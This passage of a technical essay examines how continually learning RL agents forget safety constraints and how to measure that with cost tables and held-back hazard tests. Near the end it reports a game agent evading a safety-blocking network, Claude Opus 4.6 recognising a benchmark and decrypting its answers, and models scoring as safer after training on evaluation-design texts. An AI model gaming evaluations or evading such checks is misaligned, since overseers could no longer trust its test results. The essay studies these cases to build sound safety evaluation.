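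Saunders and colleagues also read the probability of the catastrophic action directly from the policy network. After the agent had mastered the game, this probability still ranged from 10⁻⁹, at which the agent would practically never attempt the action, to 0.3. If it stayed at 0.3 for five decisions in a row, the chance of at least one attempt would be 83%. A single reading could therefore be badly misleading, depending on its timing.

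This agent kept no replay buffer and learned from fresh experience, 20 steps at a time. An agent can therefore lose caution without old catastrophes being removed from a replay buffer.

The test shows that continued learning causes the lapses, but not which part of learning is responsible. Switching off learning stops every change in the network, including the constant churn that affects policies even when they have plenty of relevant data. Testing whether the absence of hazards causes the lapses would require letting the agent keep learning while regularly showing it the forbidden zone. The result also depends on which network is frozen, because a copy frozen while the probability was near 0.3 would have made many attempts. The penalty after each attempt made the agent more cautious again, which helps to explain why attempts stayed as rare as about one frame in 100,000.

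### Synthetic experience that loses its hazards

Hazards can also disappear from experience that a model generates. In generative replay, a model learns from the agent's past experience and produces synthetic experience for further training. *Hazard Compression*, a 2026 study, examined a system of this kind that used a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. The agent also had a Lagrangian penalty for unsafe behaviour. The failure developed as follows:

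1. The penalty taught the agent to avoid violations.
2. Hazardous steps disappeared from the replay buffer.
3. The experimenters periodically retrained the diffusion model on that buffer, and it forgot the hazardous region.
4. The synthetic experience then no longer taught the agent about the hazard.

The study tracked this with DiffHz, a probe that measures how well the generator still represents hazardous experience. DiffHz fell from 13.3% to 0.6%. When the experimenters added a memory that preserved rare hazardous steps for retraining, DiffHz recovered to 8.6%, about two thirds of its original value. On a running task with a speed limit, this memory reduced constraint violations by 99.8%.

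On another task, the agent failed for a different reason: integral windup, in which a controller keeps accumulating errors it cannot correct. DiffHz stayed high, but the multiplier grew without limit. Phasing in the multiplier gradually and capping the size of the gradients reduced cost by 76% and kept 99.6% of the reward that an unconstrained agent earned. *Hazard Compression* therefore proposes watching both DiffHz and the multiplier. A low DiffHz points to forgetting in the generator, and a multiplier that keeps growing points to a failure of the penalty.

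DiffHz can fall before the agent has an accident, so it could give an early warning. But it measures the generator, not the policy, so an agent might keep slowing for people long after its generator has stopped producing them, or stop slowing for them while the generator still produces many. Some decline in DiffHz is also natural, because a safer agent leaves fewer hazards in the data for the generator to imitate. The sharp drop in violations after the repair is better evidence that this decline did harm.

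Attempts to bring hazards back into training have had mixed results. Extra sampling of catastrophes did not help Lipton and colleagues' agents, and restarting from dangerous positions made Ferguson and Law's car more cautious but no more successful. A protected store of hazardous experience worked in the other two studies. The algorithms and tasks differ too much to tell why the results varied. One possible reason is that an agent needs to remember the approach to a catastrophe as well as the catastrophe itself, as Lipton and colleagues' results with the fear model suggest.

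### Robots whose old tasks return

In *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control*, Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) trained simulated robots whose bodies changed while their speed limit stayed fixed. The robots were HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner, and Ant, which has four legs. Each had to run as far as possible without exceeding the limit. After every million training steps, the researchers removed or restored front or back legs, in an order that brought each body back at least once.

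The larger 2026 study by Coursey and colleagues used the same sequence and added one for a robot arm. The arm closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, with two million steps for each task, and then repeats all three. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal. The agent observes the mug's position, and the cost is the angle at which the mug tips. Both studies trained each algorithm five times with different random seeds.

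Three of the algorithms matter most here. CPO is a safe method with no mechanism for remembering old tasks. PPO+EWC adds elastic weight consolidation to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that ignores cost. Safe EWC is PPO+EWC, but subtracts five times the cost from the reward. The 2026 averages are below.

| Environment | Algorithm | Final reward or success rate | Forgetting score | Total cost |
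|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO+EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 |
| HalfCheetah | Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 |
| Ant | CPO | 2,709 | 0.303 | 886 |
| Ant | PPO+EWC | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
| Ant | Safe EWC | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 |
| Arm and mug | CPO | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| Arm and mug | PPO+EWC | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| Arm and mug | Safe EWC | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |

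The forgetting score is the drop in reward between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next, divided by the range of rewards seen in training. For the arm, success rate replaces reward. CPO kept its costs fairly low on the running tasks but forgot the most. PPO+EWC forgot less but ignored the speed limit. Safe EWC had low costs and low forgetting on the running tasks, but succeeded only 14% of the time with the arm.

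The 2025 study found the same pattern. On the intact HalfCheetah, the total cost was 787 for CPO, 25,044 for PPO+EWC and 680 for Safe EWC, and reward fell by 47%, 26% and 20% respectively when the task returned. The two studies are not fully independent, because their CPO results for Ant are identical apart from rounding and presumably come from the same runs. But CPO's total cost on the HalfCheetah without a front leg was 630 in 2025 and 39 in 2026, after the experimenters had changed how they tuned the algorithms.

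The most direct evidence on safety comes from the task changes. CPO's cost jumped when the arm first switched from the faucet task to the button task, and again when the button task came back later in the sequence. Safe EWC's cost did not spike at either point. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO catastrophically forgets the constraint when the reward signal changes.

### What the scores and spikes can establish

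The forgetting score measures lost reward, which is standard in this field. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise defines backward transfer, the effect of later learning on earlier tasks, as a change in performance. But an agent can become less cautious without losing reward. Coursey and colleagues tested another variant, CF-EWC, which gives less protection to weights that mattered during costly behaviour. On Ant, CF-EWC had a forgetting score of 0.006, far better than Safe EWC's 0.051, but its total cost was 36 times that of Safe EWC. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a survey of robots that improve through their own experience, concludes more generally that preserving task performance does not necessarily preserve safety.

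The total cost has a different weakness. It sums costs over all of training, so it can hide a brief relapse at the start of a visit. Comparing the cost at the end of one visit with the cost at the start of the next would reveal the relapse, and cost-based backward transfer is based on this comparison.

The published totals are also probably sums of averages logged at intervals. They can't be counts of unsafe steps, although the cost on the running tasks is 1 for each step above the speed limit. Plain PPO earned an average final reward of 3,892 per episode on the intact HalfCheetah. Over the usual 1,000 steps, this implies an average speed of at least 3.9 metres per second, well above the limit of 3.2. Such an agent must exceed the limit on a large share of its steps, but its total cost for a visit of a million steps was only 20,007, which as a count would be 2% of steps. The totals are useful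 for comparing algorithms, but they do not show whether an agent stayed within its cost limit.

A more basic problem is that the speed limit and the mug are present in every task. The agent keeps receiving data about the hazard, so these experiments do not test what happens when that data stops.

The damaged HalfCheetah comes closest to a quiet period. Nothing in plain PPO's training discourages speeding, yet its total cost fell from 20,007 with an intact body to 903 without the front leg and 1,196 without the back leg, because a damaged robot seldom runs fast enough to break the speed limit. Restoring the leg makes speeding easy again. A burst of speeding then could mean either that the agent had forgotten the speed limit or that it was applying the movements of a damaged body to an intact one.

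The arm's cost spikes are similarly ambiguous. CPO's first spike can't be due to forgetting how to push the button safely near a mug, because it had never done that task. It had learned a safe path to the faucet and now had to find a different one. The second spike is better evidence of forgetting, since CPO had mastered the button task by then. But its success rate on that task had also dropped by an average of 24 percentage points between visits, with large differences between runs. That loss of skill could also explain the spike, because a clumsier arm can knock over a mug even if the agent still tries to avoid it.

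### Agents that look safe because they have lost their skill

Lack of skill can also lower an agent's cost. Coursey and colleagues note that a poor policy usually obeys a speed limit because it can't run fast. On HalfCheetah, their experience-replay agent had the lowest forgetting score of all eight algorithms, 0.173, and less than a tenth of plain PPO's cost, but it earned only a quarter of PPO's reward. They attribute its low cost mostly to slow learning.

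Total cost over training is also misleading in the 2025 study, because it favours agents that learn slowly. For the first four or five million steps on Ant, the PPO+EWC and Safe EWC agents moved too slowly to incur much cost, while the CPO agent had already learned to run.

The arm gives the clearest example. Here are the 2026 results for each task:

| Task | CPO success | CPO total cost | Safe EWC success | Safe EWC total cost |
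|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faucet | 65% | 106,108 | 3% | 16,750 |
| Button | 100% | 8,388 | 39% | 42,172 |
| Drawer | 90% | 91,957 | 0% | 16,121 |

Safe EWC had much lower costs on the faucet and drawer, but it almost never managed to close them. On the button task, where it sometimes succeeded, its total cost was five times CPO's, even though CPO's cost spiked on that task and Safe EWC's did not. The costs vary a great deal between runs, so the factor of five is uncertain. Still, the table gives little evidence that Safe EWC had learned to work safely around the mug, since an arm that hardly reaches for anything would also leave it standing.

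The forgetting score has the same flaw, because an agent that never learned a task has nothing to forget. CPPO-PID, a Lagrangian method with a faster-reacting penalty, succeeded in 1% of the arm's episodes, and its success rate changed by no more than about one percentage point on any task. Yet its forgetting score was −0.618, the best of any algorithm and a value that would normally indicate substantial improvement between visits. The formula divides by the range of performance during training, so a tiny change produces a large score when that range is close to zero.

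Tests of physical robots can miss unsafe behaviour in the same way. *HazardArena* (2026) tested a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. In long tasks such as mixing cleaning products, a failed grasp or accumulated small errors could stop the arm from completing a dangerous act it had begun, so a test that counts only completed acts would score the attempt as safe.

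*HazardArena* addresses part of this problem by pairing each hazardous task with a safe one that needs similar movements. Training the model to refuse dangerous instructions cut its completion of hazardous tasks from 39.6% to 0.4%, but its success on the safe tasks went from 46.0% to 47.4%. A loss of skill would have lowered both figures, so it can't explain the drop in hazardous completions.

The same check is needed after a long period without hazards, since an agent may lose skill and caution together. If the warehouse robot forgot how to drive in crowded aisles and stood still, it would pass a test that counted only failures to slow down. Its lack of caution would show up once it had relearned how to drive.

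### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better experiment would start with an agent that reliably avoids a hazard in task A and make three copies of it. One copy stops learning. Another trains on new tasks in which the hazard is still present. The third trains for just as long on the same tasks with the hazard removed. All three then return to task A with learning switched off, so they can't relearn during the test. Each trial starts shortly before the agent would encounter the hazard, because an agent that rarely reaches it would otherwise look safe.

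The pattern of violations would point to the cause:

| Cause of violations | Copy that stopped learning | Copy trained with the hazard | Copy trained without the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of the hazard from training | Few | Few | Many |
| Further training in general | Few | Many | Many |
| A change in the hazard or the test conditions | Many | Many | Many |

The experimenters would also have to test each copy on task A without the hazard. If a copy can no longer do the task, a low violation rate is weak evidence that it is cautious. Several causes may operate at once, and then the size of the differences between the copies matters more than whether each copy's violations are classed as few or many.

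A small change to Coursey and colleagues' robot-arm experiment could test whether the mug's absence causes CPO's cost to spike when the button task returns. The arm works on the button, then the drawer and the faucet, then the button again. The experimenters could move the mug out of reach during the drawer and faucet tasks in some runs and leave it in place in others. If the cost spiked equally in both, the mug's absence would not be the cause. Moving the mug would be better than deleting it, because the network takes the mug's position as an input and might behave oddly if that input were blank.

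No published study appears to have run this whole experiment, but several have run parts of it. Saunders and colleagues included the copy of the agent that stops learning. *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) tested whether an agent remembered an object that had been removed from its environment. The experimenters introduced the object after 500,000 steps and removed it after 1.5 million, then used a set of test episodes to check the agent's world model, the network that predicts what will happen next. A rise in the model's errors after the removal would mean that it was forgetting the object.

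The researchers also erased the replay buffer in one version of the experiment to see what severe forgetting would look like, and the errors rose sharply. The agent that kept its buffer was far more resistant to forgetting. Deliberately causing forgetting is worth copying because it shows that the test can detect a loss. But the object was not a hazard, and an agent that predicts an object correctly may still act unsafely around it.

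Hiremath (2026), in *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization*, exposes an agent to a stimulus that leads to harm, waits, and then presents the same stimulus under matched conditions. A test of latent forgetting would need similar timing, but this procedure can't detect forgetting by a learning agent because the policy is frozen throughout and only the environment stores a record of what happened.

The nearest robotics study is *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025). Its agents first train in simulations with widely varying conditions, which expose them to unsafe states. They then adapt to one real robot, where conditions vary much less, while EWC protects the weights that mattered in simulation. According to *Who Improves the Robot?*, this reduced forgetting and kept average costs under control in the conditions tested. EWC protects only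 the policy, so the agent's learned estimates of reward and cost continue to change. The design does not exclude hazards from the second stage, so it does not guarantee a quiet period. An experimenter could add one by restricting the real robot to conditions without hazards, then test the adapted policy on the unsafe states from the simulation.

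## Measuring cost again on earlier tasks

An operator can find out whether an agent still respects an old constraint by putting the agent back in the old task and measuring its cost there. Learning has to stay off during the measurement. The operator then compares the result with the cost at the end of training on that task. The experiments with damaged robots lacked this comparison because they calculated forgetting from reward.

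### The cost table

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, set out a standard way to organise such measurements for image classifiers that learn tasks in sequence. After training on each task, they tested the classifier on all the tasks and recorded its accuracy in a table, with a row for each training stage and a column for each task.

The same table can hold costs. Let C(i,j) be the agent's expected cost per episode on task j after training stage i. The diagonal entry C(j,j) is the cost at the end of training on task j, and the entries below it are the costs on that task after later stages.

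For the warehouse robot, the column for task A contains 0.001, 0.005, 0.02 and 0.06, while the diagonal contains 0.001, 0, 0 and 0. The operating record covers only the diagonal because the robot works on one task at a time, so an operator has to run extra tests to get the other entries.

The hazard should occur as often in these tests as it did in the original task. If people appear in 20% of test episodes instead of 10%, the robot's cost doubles even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

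### Backward transfer and forgetting

Cost-based backward transfer is the average change in cost on earlier tasks. After T tasks, it is

1/(T − 1) × the sum, over tasks j = 1, …, T − 1, of [C(T,j) − C(j,j)]

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use the same formula with accuracy in place of cost, so in their version a negative value, rather than a positive one, indicates worsening.

Another measure compares the present with the best earlier result. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, trace it to a 2018 paper by Chaudhry and colleagues. For cost, it becomes

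C(T,j) − the smallest of C(j,j), …, C(T−1,j)

Suppose the cost on a task is 20 at the end of its own training, falls to 12 during a later task and is now 18. Backward transfer is −2, an improvement, but the forgetting measure is +6 because the agent has lost part of what it gained.

However, the lowest earlier cost may just be a lucky measurement. If the true cost stays at 20 and each measurement has a standard error of 2, the lowest of five measurements will average about 17.7. A sixth measurement will average 2.3 higher than that, which would look like forgetting even though the agent hasn't changed. The lowest cost may also date from before the agent could do the task, so the operator should record rewards as well as costs.

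Some versions of backward transfer leave out losses. *Continual World* (2021), a set of robot-arm tasks, replaces any drop in performance with zero before averaging. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious code, reports a similar positive-only score next to the ordinary one. If an engineer put cost into the *Continual World* formula unchanged, the score would instead keep the harmful changes, which are increases in cost, and discard the decreases. That would suit a safety test, but a reader who saw only the name "backward transfer" could not tell which changes the score included.

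### The nearest published results

Searches of preprints on safe reinforcement learning and on driving found no paper that reports backward transfer on cost, under this or any other name. Coursey and colleagues require the agent to stay within its cost limit on every earlier task, but they don't measure cost on those tasks between visits. For their 2025 study, they did test some agents on both an old and a new task throughout training to decide how strongly EWC should protect old weights, but they judged the results by reward. Recording cost in the same tests would have given them a column of the cost table.

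Chen, Tiu and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Learning for Adaptable Car-Following in Dynamic Traffic Environments*, come closest to publishing a cost table. They trained a network to follow the car ahead, first in fast traffic, then in medium traffic and then in slow traffic. After each stage, they measured how often the network caused a collision in simulated runs. These are the results for the version with no protection against forgetting:

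| After training on | Collisions in fast traffic | Collisions in medium traffic | Collisions in slow traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast traffic | 0.19% | – | – |
| Medium traffic | 0.00% | 0.65% | – |
| Slow traffic | 0.00% | 0.94% | 4.39% |

Chen and colleagues did not calculate backward transfer, but the formula gives +0.05 percentage points, the average of −0.19 and +0.29. Each test set contained roughly 1,000 events, so the changes amount to about two fewer collisions in fast traffic and three more in medium traffic. These changes are too small to establish forgetting from a single training run.

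The same network's performance changed much more. In fast traffic, its squared error in the distance to the car ahead rose from 23 to 81, while its collisions fell to zero. An operator who looked only at performance would have concluded that the network had badly forgotten how to drive in those conditions, although it was no more likely to crash.

*ContinualDrive* has much more data but a less specific measure of safety. Li and colleagues updated two planners, programs that choose a car's path, on seven groups of scenarios from real driving logs. A planner passes a scenario if it causes no collision, stays on the road, drives in the right direction and makes enough progress. A failure can therefore mean a crash or just too little progress.

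Li and colleagues compared the PlanTF planner's passes at the end of each group's own training with its passes at the end of all training. Across 12 runs and 576 comparisons, the planner lost 116 passes and gained 117. Backward transfer on the pass rate was therefore almost exactly zero, although about a fifth of the comparisons changed from a pass to a failure and another fifth from a failure to a pass. Some of these changes are random, since two runs that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios.

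Backward transfer also misses damage that occurs before the agent finishes training on a task, because its comparison starts there. PlanTF's overall driving score fell by 0.135 between the original planner and the final one, but 0.130 of that loss was already present when the planner had just finished training on each group, so backward transfer was only −0.007. Similarly, an agent whose cost was 60 at the end of a task and is still 60 today has a backward transfer of zero, even if the limit has always been 25.

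### An average that hides a broken constraint

Suppose an agent has learned three tasks, each with a cost limit of 25, and has just finished a fourth. The operator measured its cost on the old tasks at three points during task 4.

| Moment | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the task's own training | 20 | 24 | 10 |
| One third through task 4 | 16 | 19 | 15 |
| Two thirds through task 4 | 10 | 13 | 23 |
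| End of task 4 | 5 | 8 | 40 |

The changes from the first row to the last are −15, −16 and +30, so backward transfer is −1/3. The agent's cost on task 3 is now 15 over the limit, even though this score looks like a slight improvement.

The cause is the same kind of cancellation that makes a signed sum of violations misleading, except that here safe tasks offset an unsafe one. The safety condition has a separate inequality for each task, and being far below the limit on task 1 does nothing to satisfy the inequality for task 3. A better score should therefore compare each task with its own limit before combining them:

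- **Excess over the limit.** For each task, take max(0, C(T,j) − d_j), where d_j is the limit. The excesses are 0, 0 and 15, with an average of 5.
- **Worst task.** Take the largest value of C(T,j) − d_j. Here it is +15, from task 3. A negative value would mean that the agent meets every constraint, and its size would give the smallest safety margin.
- **Share of constraints still met.** This has fallen from three out of three to two out of three.

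All three scores show whether the agent satisfies the whole safety condition, but they grade failures differently. The share of constraints met is the same whether a failed task has a cost of 26 or 400. The average excess shrinks as the operator adds safe tasks. If one of 30 old tasks exceeds its limit by 15 and the rest are safe, the average is only 0.5. Adding safe tasks doesn't shrink the worst task's excess, but that score doesn't show whether the agent broke one constraint or ten. If the limits differ widely, dividing each excess by its limit keeps a task from dominating just because its costs are on a larger scale.

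To measure the effect of later training, an operator should also subtract any excess already present at the end of the task's own training. The agent whose cost was 60 throughout has an excess of 35 but has forgotten nothing.

### The area under the forgetting curve

An agent can also lose its caution during a later task and regain it before the final measurement. *Don't Forget the Critic* (2026), which studies agents that cycle through the same tasks several times, acknowledges that its end-of-training transfer score misses this kind of forgetting.

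Measuring more often helps. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato point out that the table can have more rows than tasks, which turns each column into a curve. The area under the forgetting curve is the increase in cost on task j above C(j,j), averaged over the time since the task ended, with any decrease counted as zero.

For task 3 in the example, the increases are 0, 5, 13 and 30. Joining these points with straight lines gives an average height of 11. Another agent's cost might jump to 40 in the first third of task 4 and stay there, which would give an average height of 25. A third agent with costs of 10, 40, 40 and 10 would have zero backward transfer on task 3 but an area of 20.

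The area is the agent's expected extra cost per episode when task 3 returns, assuming that the return is equally likely at any moment during task 4 and that the agent relearns nothing. If the operator knows that task 3 will return only after task 4 ends, the final measurement matters more.

*FreeMOCA*'s ordinary backward transfer is close to this idea because it averages the change in accuracy over every later stage instead of using only the last one. However, gains can cancel out losses in that average.

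Final and cumulative scores can disagree. Khadangi (2026), in *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns*, reports that removing a language model's memory components improved some of its final scores, especially on the last task, but worsened cumulative forgetting. The scores measured how well the model predicted text, so the result is relevant to choosing a score but is not evidence about safety.

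### Drift below the limit

The cost on task 3 has risen by half after the first third of training on task 4, but it does not cross the limit until the last third. An operator who watches for any rise can therefore act much earlier than one who waits for a violation. In the warehouse, the expected cost on task A is five times its original value by the end of training on task B, but still only half the limit.

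The limit is a poor trigger for an early warning because it reflects how much harm the operator will tolerate, and this has no connection with when forgetting begins. An agent that starts well below its limit can lose most of its caution before crossing it. One way to track the loss is to calculate how much of the original safety margin the agent has used up:

(C(i,j) − C(j,j)) / (d_j − C(j,j))

For task 3, the result is 33%, then 87%, then 200%. For the warehouse robot, it is 44% after task B and 211% after task C.

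This measure is less useful for an agent that starts close to its limit. Task 2 starts at 24, so a rise of 1 uses up the whole margin, and ordinary measurement error could set off the alarm. Drift can also reverse by itself. An early rise is a good reason to measure again, but it may not justify stopping training.

Some agents give no such warning. If the one-neuron robot always takes its more probable action, its cost on task A stays at zero until it stops slowing for people, and then jumps. The probability of slowing falls gradually beforehand, so to get a warning, an operator would have to record that probability as well as the cost.

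### How task order changes the result

Later tasks can restore caution as well as erode it. The warehouse robot may regain much of its caution around people if a task that rewards slow driving comes last, just before the final test, but it may lose that caution again if the slow task comes first and fast tasks follow.

Li and colleagues saw a similar effect in their other planner, Diffusion Planner. Training on scenarios with a stationary car severely damaged its driving in the other groups of scenarios, unless it also replayed old examples. When the stationary-car group came last, the version with replay ended with a driving score 0.510 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the group came fourth, the next update repaired most of the damage, and the final difference was only 0.046. Someone who saw only the final score from the second order would have concluded that replay hardly mattered.

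Averaging over a few random orders doesn't solve the problem. Lai, Zhou and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *The Lie of the Average* (2025), a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. They divided six image classes into three successive tasks of two classes each and ran all 90 possible sequences. They compared the results with those from three random sequences, the usual practice in the field.

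| Method | Worst accuracy in all 90 sequences | Worst in three random sequences | Worst in Lai and colleagues' three sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 12.50% | 26.17% | 12.50% |
| DER | 16.83% | 24.17% | 26.35% |

The random sequences made EWC's worst case look twice as good as it was. They also ranked EWC's worst case above that of DER, a method that adds a new section to the network for each task, when DER's was actually better. This is unsurprising, since three random sequences out of 90 have only a 3% chance of including the worst one. Order mattered much less for some methods built on pre-trained networks. The accuracy of one such method, RanPAC, stayed between 98.50% and 98.83% in all 90 sequences.

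Lai and colleagues propose testing an easy, a hard and a random sequence of tasks. They build the hard sequence by making successive tasks as dissimilar as possible. This method found EWC's worst case exactly, but its estimate of DER's worst case was less accurate than the one from random sampling, so even a deliberate search can miss bad orders.

Their recipe may also fail for safety constraints. The warehouse robot forgets because its network represents an empty aisle and an aisle with a person similarly, even though they call for opposite behaviour. A hard sequence for this robot would follow task A with similar tasks that reward speed. An operator could test such a sequence and report the highest cost across all the orders tried, since the constraint has to hold in whatever order the tasks arrive.

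### Filling the table when the old task is gone

Where the old task still exists, the operator can run it again. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) retested physical robot arms on old tasks after each stage of training. They scored each attempt from 0 to 100, with credit for partial progress. On five single-arm tasks, backward transfer was −81.0 when the robot trained only on new demonstrations and +1.5 when it also replayed old ones.

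Running a test like this with people in the aisles could injure someone, and the old task may no longer exist. In either case, the operator can instead use a simulator, stored hazard states, or calculations from old episodes.

A simulator lets the agent act freely and face the consequences of its mistakes without hurting anyone, but the results depend on how the simulated world responds. Li and colleagues tested the same planners with other cars that repeated their recorded movements and with other cars that reacted to traffic. The driving score of one version of PlanTF fell by 0.150 when the other cars repeated recorded movements and by 0.057 when they reacted. Similarly, if simulated people always jump out of the robot's way, the robot's measured cost will be too low.

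**Stored hazard states** are recordings of what the agent observed during past encounters. Suppose the operator saved the robot's inputs from 1,000 encounters in task A. Feeding them to the current policy gives its probability of failing to slow in each case. If the average is 60%, multiplying by the 10% chance of an encounter gives an expected cost of 0.06, the missing entry in the table. This takes little enough computation to repeat after every update.

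An operator should specifically save states from encounters. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's training method keeps the last examples from each task, which in the warehouse would mostly show empty aisles. States that the agent also trains on are no longer an independent test, because the agent may behave well only in those states.

A stored state also tests only the agent's next action. The old robot drove cautiously while recording, so the recordings may not include the high speeds at which the current robot would approach a person. *ContinualDrive* gives evidence that this matters. The final PlanTF planner predicted human drivers' paths in recorded situations better than the original did in 6 of 12 runs, but it scored worse in all 12 when the planners drove in simulation. The recorded situations did reveal the most severe failures, so a bad result on stored states is a useful warning, even though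 a good one doesn't establish that the agent is safe.

**Off-policy estimation** uses the costs of complete old episodes to estimate what the current policy would have incurred. "Off-policy" means that a different policy produced the data. The standard technique, importance weighting, counts an old episode more heavily if the current policy is more likely to act that way than the old policy was:

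estimated cost = average, over old episodes, of (importance weight × cost of the episode)

importance weight = product, over the steps of the episode, of (current policy's probability of the action taken ÷ old policy's probability of that action)

The operator doesn't need a model of the environment, because the environment's probabilities cancel here too. But the log must include the probability that the old policy gave to each action, and the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action that the current one might take. If both conditions hold, the estimate is correct on average.

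Individual estimates can be far off, though. Suppose the log contains 1,000 encounters from the end of task A, when the robot had a 1% chance of failing to slow for a person, and the current robot has a 60% chance. For that one decision, each old failure has a weight of 0.60/0.01 = 60, while successes add nothing to the estimate because they aren't violations. If the log contains 10 failures, the estimate is 10 × 60/1,000 = 0.6 violations per encounter, which is correct. But the number of failures varies by chance, and each one changes the estimate by 0.06. The standard error is about 0.19, compared with 0.015 for watching the current robot through 1,000 real encounters. Matching that precision would take about 150 times as many old encounters.

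The problem gets worse the safer the old policy was. A log of only 100 old encounters has a 37% chance of containing no failures. The estimate would then be zero even for a robot that fails to slow for most people.

Long episodes increase the variance because the weight is a product of one ratio per step. The one-neuron robot's chance of slowing in an empty aisle fell from 0.88 to 0.05. It now drives ten steps in a row at full speed about 60% of the time, but its old policy would have done so about once in 1.6 billion attempts, so no realistic log contains such a run. Starting each calculation when a person comes into view avoids this problem, but it assumes that the current robot would reach the same situations as the old one.

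Engineers often cap large weights to steady the estimate. With a cap of 10, the estimate from the 1,000 encounters falls from 0.6 to 0.1 violations per encounter. Because costs are never negative, capping can only lower the estimate, which makes the robot look safer than it is.

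## Tests with held-back hazardous scenarios

Rerunning an old task reproduces its hazard only as often as the hazard used to occur. In the warehouse, nine out of ten repeat episodes of task A would contain no person and so would not test the robot's caution. In a held-back hazard test, the operator puts the agent directly into a hazardous scenario and records what it does to estimate the conditional violation probability. Multiplying this probability by an encounter rate gives the expected violations for task A, or for a busier warehouse where the robot has never worked.

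### How to build the test

1. List the situations in which the agent could break the old constraint, and collect examples of each.
2. Set the test scenarios aside, and keep them out of all later training and out of the choice of checkpoint.
3. Start the agent in the hazardous state or shortly before it.
4. Switch learning off.
5. Let the agent act. Record its actions, the probability it gave to each, and how close it came to a violation.
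6. Run the same scenarios on the checkpoint from the end of the old task.

The best time to collect examples is early in training on the old task, while the agent still makes mistakes. When Saunders and colleagues began training their Pong agent, it attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations, and a person could label 120 of them in about four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, the rate fell to about one in 100,000. They calculate that collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days.

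Each trial should start far enough from the hazard that the agent can still avoid it, but close enough that the agent is likely to encounter it. Saunders and colleagues distinguish catastrophes that an agent can avoid at the last moment from those it can't. In Pong, the paddle can move away just before it enters the forbidden zone, but a player who is about to lose a point may have made the decisive error hundreds of frames earlier. A robot at full speed one metre from a person can't slow down in time, however cautious it is. If it starts too far away, it may turn into another aisle and never meet the person. It is better to test several starting distances and speeds than one, and the operator should drop any start from which no policy could succeed. If the agent's network has a memory of recent steps, each trial should also begin with a few seconds of ordinary driving, because a blank memory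 is an unusual condition.

Switching learning off requires freezing the weights and any running averages used to rescale inputs. Many agents keep such averages, and a long series of hazards would shift them. The agent must also not write the trials to its replay buffer, or the test will become training data at the next update.

The operator also needs a reliable way to recognise violations. For the game Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues trained a network to block moves that would get the player killed. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to die in the top right corner of the screen without triggering the block, and its death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. A network that scores hazard tests could miss violations in the same way, so in a simulator it is safer to use the built-in collision record.

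Simulated hazards may be unrealistic, however, and real ones are dangerous to stage. Saunders and colleagues consider it infeasible to simulate people accurately for many tasks, and they regard tasks that involve people as the most safety-critical. A warehouse operator could push a dummy into the aisle while the robot drives at reduced speed, then recreate the scene in the simulator. If the robot slows at the same point in both, that is some evidence that the simulator is accurate for scenes too dangerous to stage. But the test can't show whether the simulator accurately models human reactions, such as stepping sideways in alarm, because a dummy doesn't react.

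### How test scores leak

The agent has to learn about a hazard from some examples, so the operator holds back particular scenarios rather than the whole hazard. Suppose the operator designs 1,000 simulated encounters for task A, trains the robot on 800 and keeps 200 for testing. If many encounters differ only in the colour of the person's jacket, a random split will put near-copies of the test scenarios into training. Splitting by aisle or walking route avoids this.

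An agent that trains on its test scenarios can learn to handle those cases and still fail on others. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, saw this with simulated humanoids that had to stay on their feet. One of their tests restarted the humanoid from every position that had led to a fall during training. One of five agents never fell in this test but still fell from other positions.

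Choosing a checkpoint by its test score makes its failure rate look too low, even if the agent never trains on the test scenarios. Suppose task D produces 20 checkpoints, every one of which fails to slow for 20% of people. The operator tests each on 50 scenarios and deploys the one with the fewest failures. By luck alone, the chosen checkpoint will fail about 5 times on average, a rate of 10%, which is half the true rate. Using one set of scenarios to choose the checkpoint and another to report its score removes this error. The same applies if an engineer keeps adjusting the strength of EWC until the test comes out well. The old scenarios can then go into training, but the engineer needs new ones for the next test.

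Selection can also exaggerate a loss. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a language model on harmful medical advice and looked for changes in seven kinds of behaviour. The clearest change was a rise in self-interested answers, and the share of acceptable answers fell by 18 points. Because Kaplan had picked this behaviour after seeing the results, he wrote new questions for the main experiment, where the drop was 12 points. The first estimate was imprecise, so chance could explain the difference, but some shrinkage is expected after such selection.

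Held-back scenarios can also leak to agents that read text. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) notes that test answers reach the public web through papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model that searches the web can find them. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A model may not need the answers to score better. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning on synthetic documents about the design of evaluations made models score as safer, although they didn't mention being tested. An operator who publishes a detailed account of a hazard test should therefore expect later models to have read it.

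### Old copies, new variants and hazards inside the new task

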